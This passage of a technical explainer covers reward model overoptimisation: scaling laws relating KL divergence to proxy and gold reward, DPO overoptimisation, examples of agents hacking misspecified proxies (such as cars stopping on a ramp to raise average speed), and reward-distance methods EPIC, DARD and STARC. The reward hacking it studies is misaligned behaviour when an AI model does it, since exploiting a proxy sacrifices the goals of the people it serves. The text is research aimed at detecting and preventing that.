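The horizontal axis should show how hard the agent has optimised the proxy. Training steps are the easiest measure, because the evaluator only has to save the agent at intervals and score each copy, but a step changes the agent more at a high learning rate than at a low one. For best-of-n sampling, n is the natural choice. To see what happens as agents become more capable, the evaluator can plot agent size, but each point then needs its own training run.

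For language models, the usual axis is the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the trained model π produces. If π is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as π₀ to give each of those responses, the divergence is 1, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

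KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting its proxy or gold reward, as a switch from British to American spelling might. An evaluator can instead compare methods by plotting gold reward against proxy reward. The two methods look much more alike on this plot, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold reward.

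The proxy and the true reward have different units. Gao and colleagues subtracted the starting model's average from each, so that both curves begin at 0 on the vertical axis. Further optimisation is wasted if the proxy curve keeps rising while the true curve is flat, and harmful once the true curve turns down. If both curves are flat, the optimiser has stalled, and the plot doesn't show what a stronger optimiser would do.

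These curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. One prompt in the study was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

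### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured such curves for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. With d = √KL, they found that the gain in gold reward over the starting model follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors cancel the gain sooner. Both formulas were chosen because they fitted the data, without a theory behind them. There is still good evidence for the best-of-n formula, which was chosen using results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

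The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, true reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates per prompt.

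| n | KL | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain returns to zero at d = 4, twice the peak distance, but reaching that point would take about 24 million candidates. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 (7.4 nats). It returns to zero at e times the peak distance, here d = 7.39.

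The caption on the paper's plot of predicted maximum gold scores gives α/2β, which is the position of the best-of-n formula's peak, not its height. In the example, the position is 2 and the height is 1.

The best n is hard to estimate. Suppose an evaluator measures a gain of 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.9375 at d = 1.5, then solves for α and β. This gives the curve in the table, which peaks at n = 147. If the second measurement had been 0.90, the estimated peak would be at n = 57, and if it had been 0.975, at n = 765. But the curve is flat near the top, so choosing either of these values would lose less than 4% of the maximum gain.

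The study also varied the size of the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for every size, and the peak depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave much better results.

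Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score. The team tested only these two sizes.

They also tested the usual KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, so stopping early would have worked as well. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

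The formula also estimates how much fresh labels help. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the predicted gain rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5, d = 4 and k = 4, it rises from 1.2 to 4.0. This prediction assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β as the first, and that the distances covered in the rounds add up.

### Matching the KL budget to the data

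Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues filled this gap with the bound described earlier for noiseless and noisy labels. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Each term comes from a separate limit. The first is that a policy at a KL divergence of K from the initial policy can raise the average gold reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, even if it is trained on the gold reward itself. The second comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, about 2pM of these do. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best of those 2pM is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The comparisons contain no information about any other response,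 so a policy cannot do better by choosing among the rest.

Only the smaller limit matters. If K is well below log(pM), the policy doesn't use all the information in the data. If K is well above it, the extra freedom brings no gain and may let the policy exploit errors in the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), by 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates.

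Collecting more data helps only modestly. If p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain from 3.6σ to 4.2σ.

This rule gives the rate at which the budget should grow, but not where to stop. Nobody knows p for a real task, and the theory guarantees much less than it allows. The guaranteed gain depends on log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM). With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, these are 2.0 and 8.7 nats, which correspond to best-of-20 and best-of-16,000.

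The theory also describes an ideal proxy, which assigns each response its expected gold reward given the data. Over-optimising this proxy brings no further gain but does no harm on average. Real proxies are imperfect neural networks, and their gold curves can fall. The law therefore predicts how high the peak can be, but not how steeply the curve falls after it.

The researchers tested the claim about data with the 70-billion-parameter gold model, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they scored up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the n with the highest average gold reward, and compared that peak reward with √log M. The formula a + b√log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation between peaks when the labels were noiseless, and roughly 95 to 96% when about a third of them were reversed.

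Other formulas sometimes fit nearly as well as √log M. For the smallest proxy and best-of-n sampling, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to matter. √log M had a clearer advantage for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies when the labels were noiseless. The data rule out much faster growth, since √M explained 80% and M only 57%.

The researchers chose the best n for each proxy after seeing its gold scores, so they did not test whether setting K by log M finds the peak in advance. They also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model, rather than training a new one. For now, the law is most useful for deciding which budgets to try when M changes, but finding the best of those budgets still requires some gold or human scores.

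### Overoptimisation without an explicit reward model

Some methods train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, so there is no proxy curve to plot. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL budget, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/c), with c as the strength of the KL penalty. Solving this for r gives

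r(y) = c log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant has no effect on preferences, so DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly. The policy contains an implicit reward function, which can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with ones written by people. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

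When the penalty was weak, the models were usually at their best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse. An evaluator who saved the model only at the end of each pass would have missed the peak. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Penalising long summaries changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

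The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, which has the same form as their best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The results support a peak followed by a decline but don't single out one formula. GPT-4's judgment, used here in place of the true reward, may also differ from people's.

### When more capable agents do worse

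A learned reward that works for one agent may fail for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine hand-written proxies in four simulated environments. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether larger agents earned less true reward, and whether the drop was sudden.

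| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward drops | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
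| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Small agents merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger agents learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raises the average because the many cars on the highway go faster, but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrive.

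In the pandemic task, larger agents brought in restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the rules were strict when the public could see little sign of infection, and the proxy reward left out the political damage from that.

The glucose result depends on whose preferences define the true reward. Larger agents gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At $0.32 a unit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. A patient who cared only about health would have preferred the larger agents.

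These counts also depend on the measure of capability. The Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement is not among the five failures in the table, yet the true reward from training on it first rose and then fell during training. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The proxy and the true reward were usually strongly correlated across runs of the same agent, even when larger agents did badly. The correlation was somewhat lower after training than near the start, but it was negative only for the average-speed proxy. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that optimising the proxy harder is safe.

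Sudden drops in true reward are hard to predict by testing small agents and extrapolating. The small traffic agents all merged, so nothing in their scores indicated that larger ones would stop. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. The detectors worked well in some tasks, but each performed close to chance in at least one.

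### Why the curves part

The simplest explanation is noise. If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a lucky error. Gao and colleagues show that when both are normally distributed, the expected gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward times

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Because this fraction is constant, the true reward would keep rising for as long as the proxy does, only more slowly. Noise of this kind can explain a gap between the curves but not a decline in the true reward.

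They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score very long answers highly even when people would prefer short ones. Gans (2026) makes a related point in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, using an economic model in which training on a partly spurious reward amplifies the spurious part.

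*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that true reward can decline even when the proxy's errors are small and the agent visits nothing unusual. Suppose a robot can idle, sweep or dust at each step, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 3 but proxy rewards of 0, 3 and 2. It starts by choosing at random, and training always changes its action probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

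| Stage | Idle | Sweep | Dust | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No idling left | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first, the robot mostly replaces idling with work, and both the proxy reward and the true reward go up. Once it has stopped idling, it can earn more proxy reward only by sweeping instead of dusting, which lowers the true reward. The proxy's error about sweeping and dusting was the same throughout, but it did little harm while the robot could still increase its reward by idling less.

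A policy's occupancy measure lists how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. All the achievable occupancy measures together form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Training that follows the steepest route moves straight through the interior in the direction of the proxy reward. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°. When the route reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along the surface, and each turn may take it in a direction that lowers the true reward.

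The angle between the learned and true rewards, measured after removing the parts that affect every policy equally, is 38° in the robot example. A smaller angle makes true reward less likely to fall. Further optimisation raises the risk because each turn in the route leaves it less aligned with the original direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in thousands of small random environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They blended random pairs of reward functions to make proxies of varying quality, so this figure is not an estimate for rewards that people design or learn from data.

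The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ, optimisation should stop as soon as the proxy gain per unit of distance moved in the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. In the robot example, that length is 2.16, so θ = 38° gives a threshold of 1.34. The gain per unit is 2.16 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops optimisation at exactly the right point, when the robot has just stopped idling.

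The rule depends on a correct bound on the angle. If someone wrongly believed that θ was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.56, and the robot would end up sweeping all the time. The rule is also very cautious, because it stops when any true reward within the angle could start to fall. In the experiments it prevented every decline, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. It also requires estimates of how often the agent takes each action in each state, which take a lot of computation and are noisy in large tasks. Finally, the theory assumes that training roughly follows the steepest route.

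### Why almost every proxy could fail

Looking for a proxy that can never cause true reward to decline is nearly hopeless, at least if an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every pair of rewards is hackable in this setting.

If two rewards each give some policies higher returns than others but rank the policies differently, they point in different directions in the space of occupancy measures. Any policy in the interior of that space can therefore be changed slightly to raise one return and lower the other. This explains the result, which also holds among policies within some small distance of the best proxy return, because such changes exist there too.

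Safe proxies do exist if the agent has only a finite number of policies. Suppose a robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, each worth 1, and its proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room completely or skip it, more proxy reward never means less true reward. At worst, the robot cleans one more of the rooms the proxy counts but skips the kitchen, which leaves the true reward unchanged. A proxy that counts only the attic is not safe, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

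Even the first proxy is unsafe if the robot's policy can be random. A robot that cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Training that moved the robot from the second policy to the first would raise its proxy reward but lower its true reward.

But training may never take that path. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The definition is more useful when applied to a small set of relevant policies. For instance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee about only two policies, the optimal policy for their repaired reward and a reference policy.

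### Hacking relative to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces this all-or-nothing definition with one that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This requirement excludes functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the opposite of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

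An agent avoids hacking in this sense if its true reward stays at or above the base policy's, which is a weaker requirement than reaching the peak. In the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward starts to decline at d = 2 but falls below the starting model's only after d = 4. An agent can therefore have a large regret without having hacked its reward. If the base policy is the model before training, hacking in this sense corresponds to a negative normalised drop ratio.

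The correlation between the two rewards depends heavily on the base policy. In the sweeping robot example, it is 0.79 when the robot acts at random. The fully trained robot earns a true reward of 2.00, more than the random policy's 1.67, so this doesn't count as hacking. If the base policy is instead the robot that has just stopped idling, the correlation is −1, because only sweeping and dusting are left and the rewards disagree about them. The proxy reward then doesn't qualify as a proxy. The fall in true reward from 2.40 to 2.00 therefore doesn't count as hacking under either base policy.

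The definition does lead to a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward. With both gains in units of each reward's standard deviation under the base policy, it is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 9, the true gain is at least 0.77. If χ² is 25, the lower bound is −0.20, so the true reward may have fallen. This bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that matches the true reward and an unrelated part, which can contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain.

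This suggests penalising χ² instead of the usual KL divergence between action probabilities. χ² can be much larger when the trained policy makes rare behaviour common. If the base policy does something once in 1,000 steps and the trained policy does it half the time, the KL divergence between these frequencies is 2.8, but χ² is 249. A correlation measured under the base policy contains very little information about such rare behaviour, so a large penalty makes sense. Comparing occupancy measures also catches small changes in action that lead to very different states, such as a slight turn of the steering wheel that takes a car off the road.

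Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and a language model. Penalising changes in occupancy gave more true reward than the base policy in all four, while the usual penalty on action probabilities was hard to tune in some. The method needs a separate neural network to estimate the divergence, and its guarantee depends on r, which someone has to measure by scoring the base policy's behaviour with the true reward. If they overestimate r, the subtracted term is too small and the limit may imply an improvement that does not happen.

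## Measuring the distance between reward functions without training an agent

The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues is based on the correlation between a proxy and the true reward, which an evaluator can measure without training an agent. Reward distances use this idea as a standalone test. The evaluator computes two reward functions on a sample of transitions, removes the differences that don't matter, and summarizes the remaining differences in one number.

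The distance between two reward functions is a useful check on a policy score because the two measures fail in different ways. Computing a distance doesn't require training an agent, so failed training can't distort it, and some distances apply to every environment with the same states and actions. But the evaluator needs the true reward of each transition, so distances are mostly useful in experiments that use a stand-in for the true reward.

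### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such method, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It has two steps. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently. We take the reward for moving from s to s′, add γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtract the average reward for leaving s, and subtract γ times the average of all rewards. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for moving from s to s′ and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the effect of the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes what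 remains.

The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1. Because of the square root, rewards a modest distance apart are still highly correlated. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to ρ = 0.98, and 0.3 to ρ = 0.82.

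A world with two states, x and y, is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, γ is 0.5 and every move is equally common in the coverage distribution. The first reward is 1 for entering y and 0 for entering x. The second reward adds shaping to the first, with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 1.

| Move | First reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
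| x → y | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| y → x | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| y → y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw columns have a correlation of 0.83, so their Pearson distance is about 0.29, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policies. To adjust the shaped reward, we need its averages, which are 0.75 for leaving x, −0.25 for leaving y and 0.25 overall. The move from x to y then becomes

1.5 + 0.5 × (−0.25) − 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5.

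The other moves work the same way. After step 1 the two rewards are identical, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. A third reward, which gives 1 for staying put in either state, has a distance of 0.71 from both.

EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on a pair of equivalent rewards, whose distance should be 0. One method used gradient descent to search for the shaping that best matches one reward to the other, and it gave a distance of 0.58. The other correlated the returns of whole episodes and gave 0.56.

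A large task has too many states to average over all of them, so the evaluator uses samples. With 4,096 transitions to compare and another 4,096 state–action pairs for the averages, each reward function must be evaluated millions of times, but each evaluation takes little compute. In a simple task with five reward functions, all 25 comparisons took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Training agents on the five reward functions with three seeds each would have taken over four hours.

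### The Mirage reward

An EPIC distance depends on the coverage distribution, and a bad choice can hide a fatal error. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where new agents had done well when trained on the regression and preference rewards and badly when trained on the two AIRL rewards. They used three coverage distributions, taken from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two with a 5% chance at each step.

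They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
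| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column, and that order matches how well new agents trained on them did in the original maze. Mirage is an exception because it looks better than any learned reward under random or expert coverage, but agents trained on it earned −30.4, about as little as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

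The mirage state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall. A random policy seldom reaches it, and it is off an expert's path to the goal. The mixture reaches it more often because its expert steps take it around the wall and its random steps then take it off that path.

Training exposed the fault without such planning because it pushes an agent towards whatever earns the most learned reward. A coverage distribution is fixed in advance, so the evaluator has to guess where the errors might be. Gleave and colleagues point out that training has a similar limit, since it tests only the transitions that agents visit. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Pairing states at random covers more, but it wastes much of the sample on impossible moves, such as teleporting through the wall.

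### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy that is optimal for r̂ is at most

16K ‖r‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖r‖₂ is the typical size of the true rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the moves that the two optimal policies make. If one of these policies makes a certain move half the time, but the move makes up only 5% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 10.

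The bound is usually too loose to report as a number. With K = 10 and γ = 0.99, a distance of only 0.01 limits the regret to 160 times the typical reward. If half the rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the typical reward is 0.7 and the bound is 113, although no policy's regret could exceed 100. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 40,000 for 100 states and four actions.

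The theorem is more useful in the limit, where it implies that regret goes to 0 as the distance does, provided that the coverage distribution includes what both optimal policies do. Mirage is consistent with this because its optimal policy spends its time at a state that expert coverage almost never includes, which makes K so large that the bound allows a complete failure. An evaluator can't check K directly without knowing the optimal policy for r̂, and the distance was supposed to make finding that policy unnecessary.

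The first step of EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the guarantee also applies to untested environments. For example, two hand-written rewards for a 3-by-3 grid have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves as intended, so a policy score would show no difference between them. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour to avoid a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, so the difference can be detected before anyone builds the slippery version.

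A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret. In the earlier example where the next state is always random, a policy optimized for −r has no regret under r, but the EPIC distance between −r and r is 1.

### DARD: using the transition dynamics

Because S and S′ are independent, EPIC's averages include moves between any two states, even impossible moves. This is deliberate, since a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But it is a problem for learned rewards, because a neural network trained on real moves gives arbitrary values for impossible ones.

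Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to avoid this. It needs a model of the environment's transitions, which can itself be learned. The first step becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Potential shaping still cancels exactly, and the second step is the same Pearson distance. Only the last term can include impossible moves, and those are between states close to s and s′.

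They tested DARD on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward (×1,000) under random coverage, along with the average true return of agents trained on it.

| Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
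| Preferences | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the preference reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although agents trained on the preference reward earned far less. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances differ by only 14, even though the regression reward is nearly perfect and the preference reward loses more than half the return. The size of the gap between DARD distances is therefore a poor guide to how much return an agent will lose.

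In a second task, an agent had to dodge bouncing balls. Agents trained on the regression reward did better than those trained on the true reward, yet EPIC gave the regression reward a distance of 0.69, almost that of an unrelated reward. DARD gave it 0.03. The researchers had deliberately given the learned rewards input features that behave badly on impossible moves, so the size of EPIC's failure is not typical.

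DARD can be unreliable when a robot moves only slightly at each step and its reward changes smoothly. All the nearby moves then have almost the same reward, so small errors in r̂ can dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, where EPIC had worked well. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay the same.

Skalse and colleagues also raise theoretical objections to DARD. Applying its first step to a reward can change the reward by more than potential shaping, and applying the step twice can give a different result from applying it once. It is unclear whether the adjusted reward ranks policies in the same order as the original, and no one has proved a regret bound for DARD. They also construct a case where two rewards agree on every possible transition but have a positive DARD distance. This example depends on including impossible transitions in the coverage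 distribution, which an evaluator who samples real transitions would not do.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with three steps. The first, canonicalisation, converts all rewards that rank policies alike to a common form, apart from their scale. A practical way to do this is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)].

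Here S′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. The second step removes the scale by dividing the result by its norm, a measure of its overall size. The third step measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

If both of the last steps use the ordinary Euclidean norm, distances range from 0 to 2, which is twice the EPIC scale, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

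In the two-state example, suppose the agent can choose its next state. A random policy has a value of 1 in both states under the first reward. Under the shaped reward, its value is still 1 in x but 0 in y. The formula gives −0.5 for going to x and 0.5 for going to y under either reward, so the STARC distance is 0 too.

STARC distances differ from EPIC when an action can have more than one outcome. VAL averages over those outcomes, so a STARC distance is unaffected by the third kind of harmless change, which moves reward between them, as well as by scaling and shaping. The distance is therefore 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment.

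### Two ways to bound regret

Let training on r̂ replace a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that earns at least as much learned reward. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if the loss of true return always satisfies

J_r(π₁) − J_r(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_r − min J_r) · d(r, r̂),

for some constant U that doesn't depend on the rewards. Dividing by the term in brackets gives the loss as a share of the range of achievable returns, as in range-normalised regret. Every STARC distance is sound. EPIC is not, although it has the regret bound above.

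An example shows how both statements can be true. A robot presses a left or a right button at each step, and then a fair coin flip determines whether the next state is heads or tails. Both reward functions give +100 for heads and −100 for tails. The true reward also gives 1 for pressing left, and the learned reward gives 1 for pressing right.

The coin payments dominate the correlation, which is 0.99995, so the EPIC distance is only 0.005. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to press left every time, which has an expected return of 10. The optimal policy for r̂ is to press right, which has an expected return of 0, the worst possible. EPIC's bound still holds because it is proportional to the size of the rewards, about 100 here. It allows a regret of more than 100, although the largest possible regret is 10.

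Under VAL, the coin payments average out to zero. This leaves +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right under the true reward, and −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right under the learned reward. The STARC distance between the two is 2, the maximum.

STARC also gives a lower bound on the worst case. For any r and r̂, there is some pair of policies where r̂ doesn't object to the change from π₁ to π₂, but the loss of true return is at least

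L · (max J_r − min J_r) · d(r, r̂),

for some positive constant L. The reason is the same geometry that makes almost every pair of rewards hackable. If any angle remains between the two rewards after canonicalisation has removed the harmless differences, some change of policy must raise one return and lower the other. A wider angle allows a larger loss. EPIC has no such bound because it leaves some harmless differences in place.

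The lower bound describes the worst pair of policies, which may be unrelated to the agent that someone trains. In the earlier example, a user prefers A to B to C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. If the values are 2, 1 and 0 in each order and the agent chooses once, the standardised rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and a STARC distance of 1. An agent that is optimal for the learned reward picks A and loses no true reward. But an agent that picks A or B with equal probability could switch to C without losing any learned reward, and its true return would fall from 1.5 to 0. The distance therefore reveals a fault that the policy score misses, but it can't show whether that fault will affect a trained agent.

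Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances with both upper and lower bounds on regret agree up to constant factors, so another distance with the same guarantees can improve on STARC only in those constants. The constants still matter in practice, since a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of 10%.

### The price of depending on the dynamics

A STARC distance applies to one set of transition probabilities. Suppose someone rewires the left button in the coin example to produce heads 60% of the time. Pressing left now earns an average of 21 under the true reward and 20 under the learned one, while pressing right earns 0 and 1. Pressing left is much better under both rewards, so a robot trained on the learned reward behaves perfectly. The STARC distance of 2, calculated for the original button, is now badly wrong, and the EPIC distance of 0.005 is a better guide.

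Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because an evaluator can recompute the distance with the new environment's dynamics, and VAL only requires samples from that environment. That is reasonable if the new environment already exists, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a reward is safe to reuse in environments nobody has seen yet.

Another concern is the computation needed to estimate V^π. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that estimating a value function is iterative and can take about as much work as learning a policy, which is the work a direct comparison is meant to avoid. The objection is only partly convincing, because π stays fixed and the estimate therefore can't fail through poor exploration as training can. But the estimate can be noisy, as an experiment in Reacher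 shows.

Skalse and colleagues used VAL there to compare the true reward with four others. One differed from it only by random potential shaping, so the real distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. They attribute this to sampling noise, which cannot cancel out in a sum of absolute values. The negative of the true reward should be at distance 2 but was estimated at 1.71, so the noise seems to pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimates still ranked the four rewards correctly, with the shaped reward closest, followed by one with a second, lesser target (1.26), a random reward (1.38) and the negative. An evaluator could use such estimates to rank rewards, but not to decide whether any is good enough.

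### How well distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues also ran the largest comparison. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards, and correlated each distance with the regret of optimal policies.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
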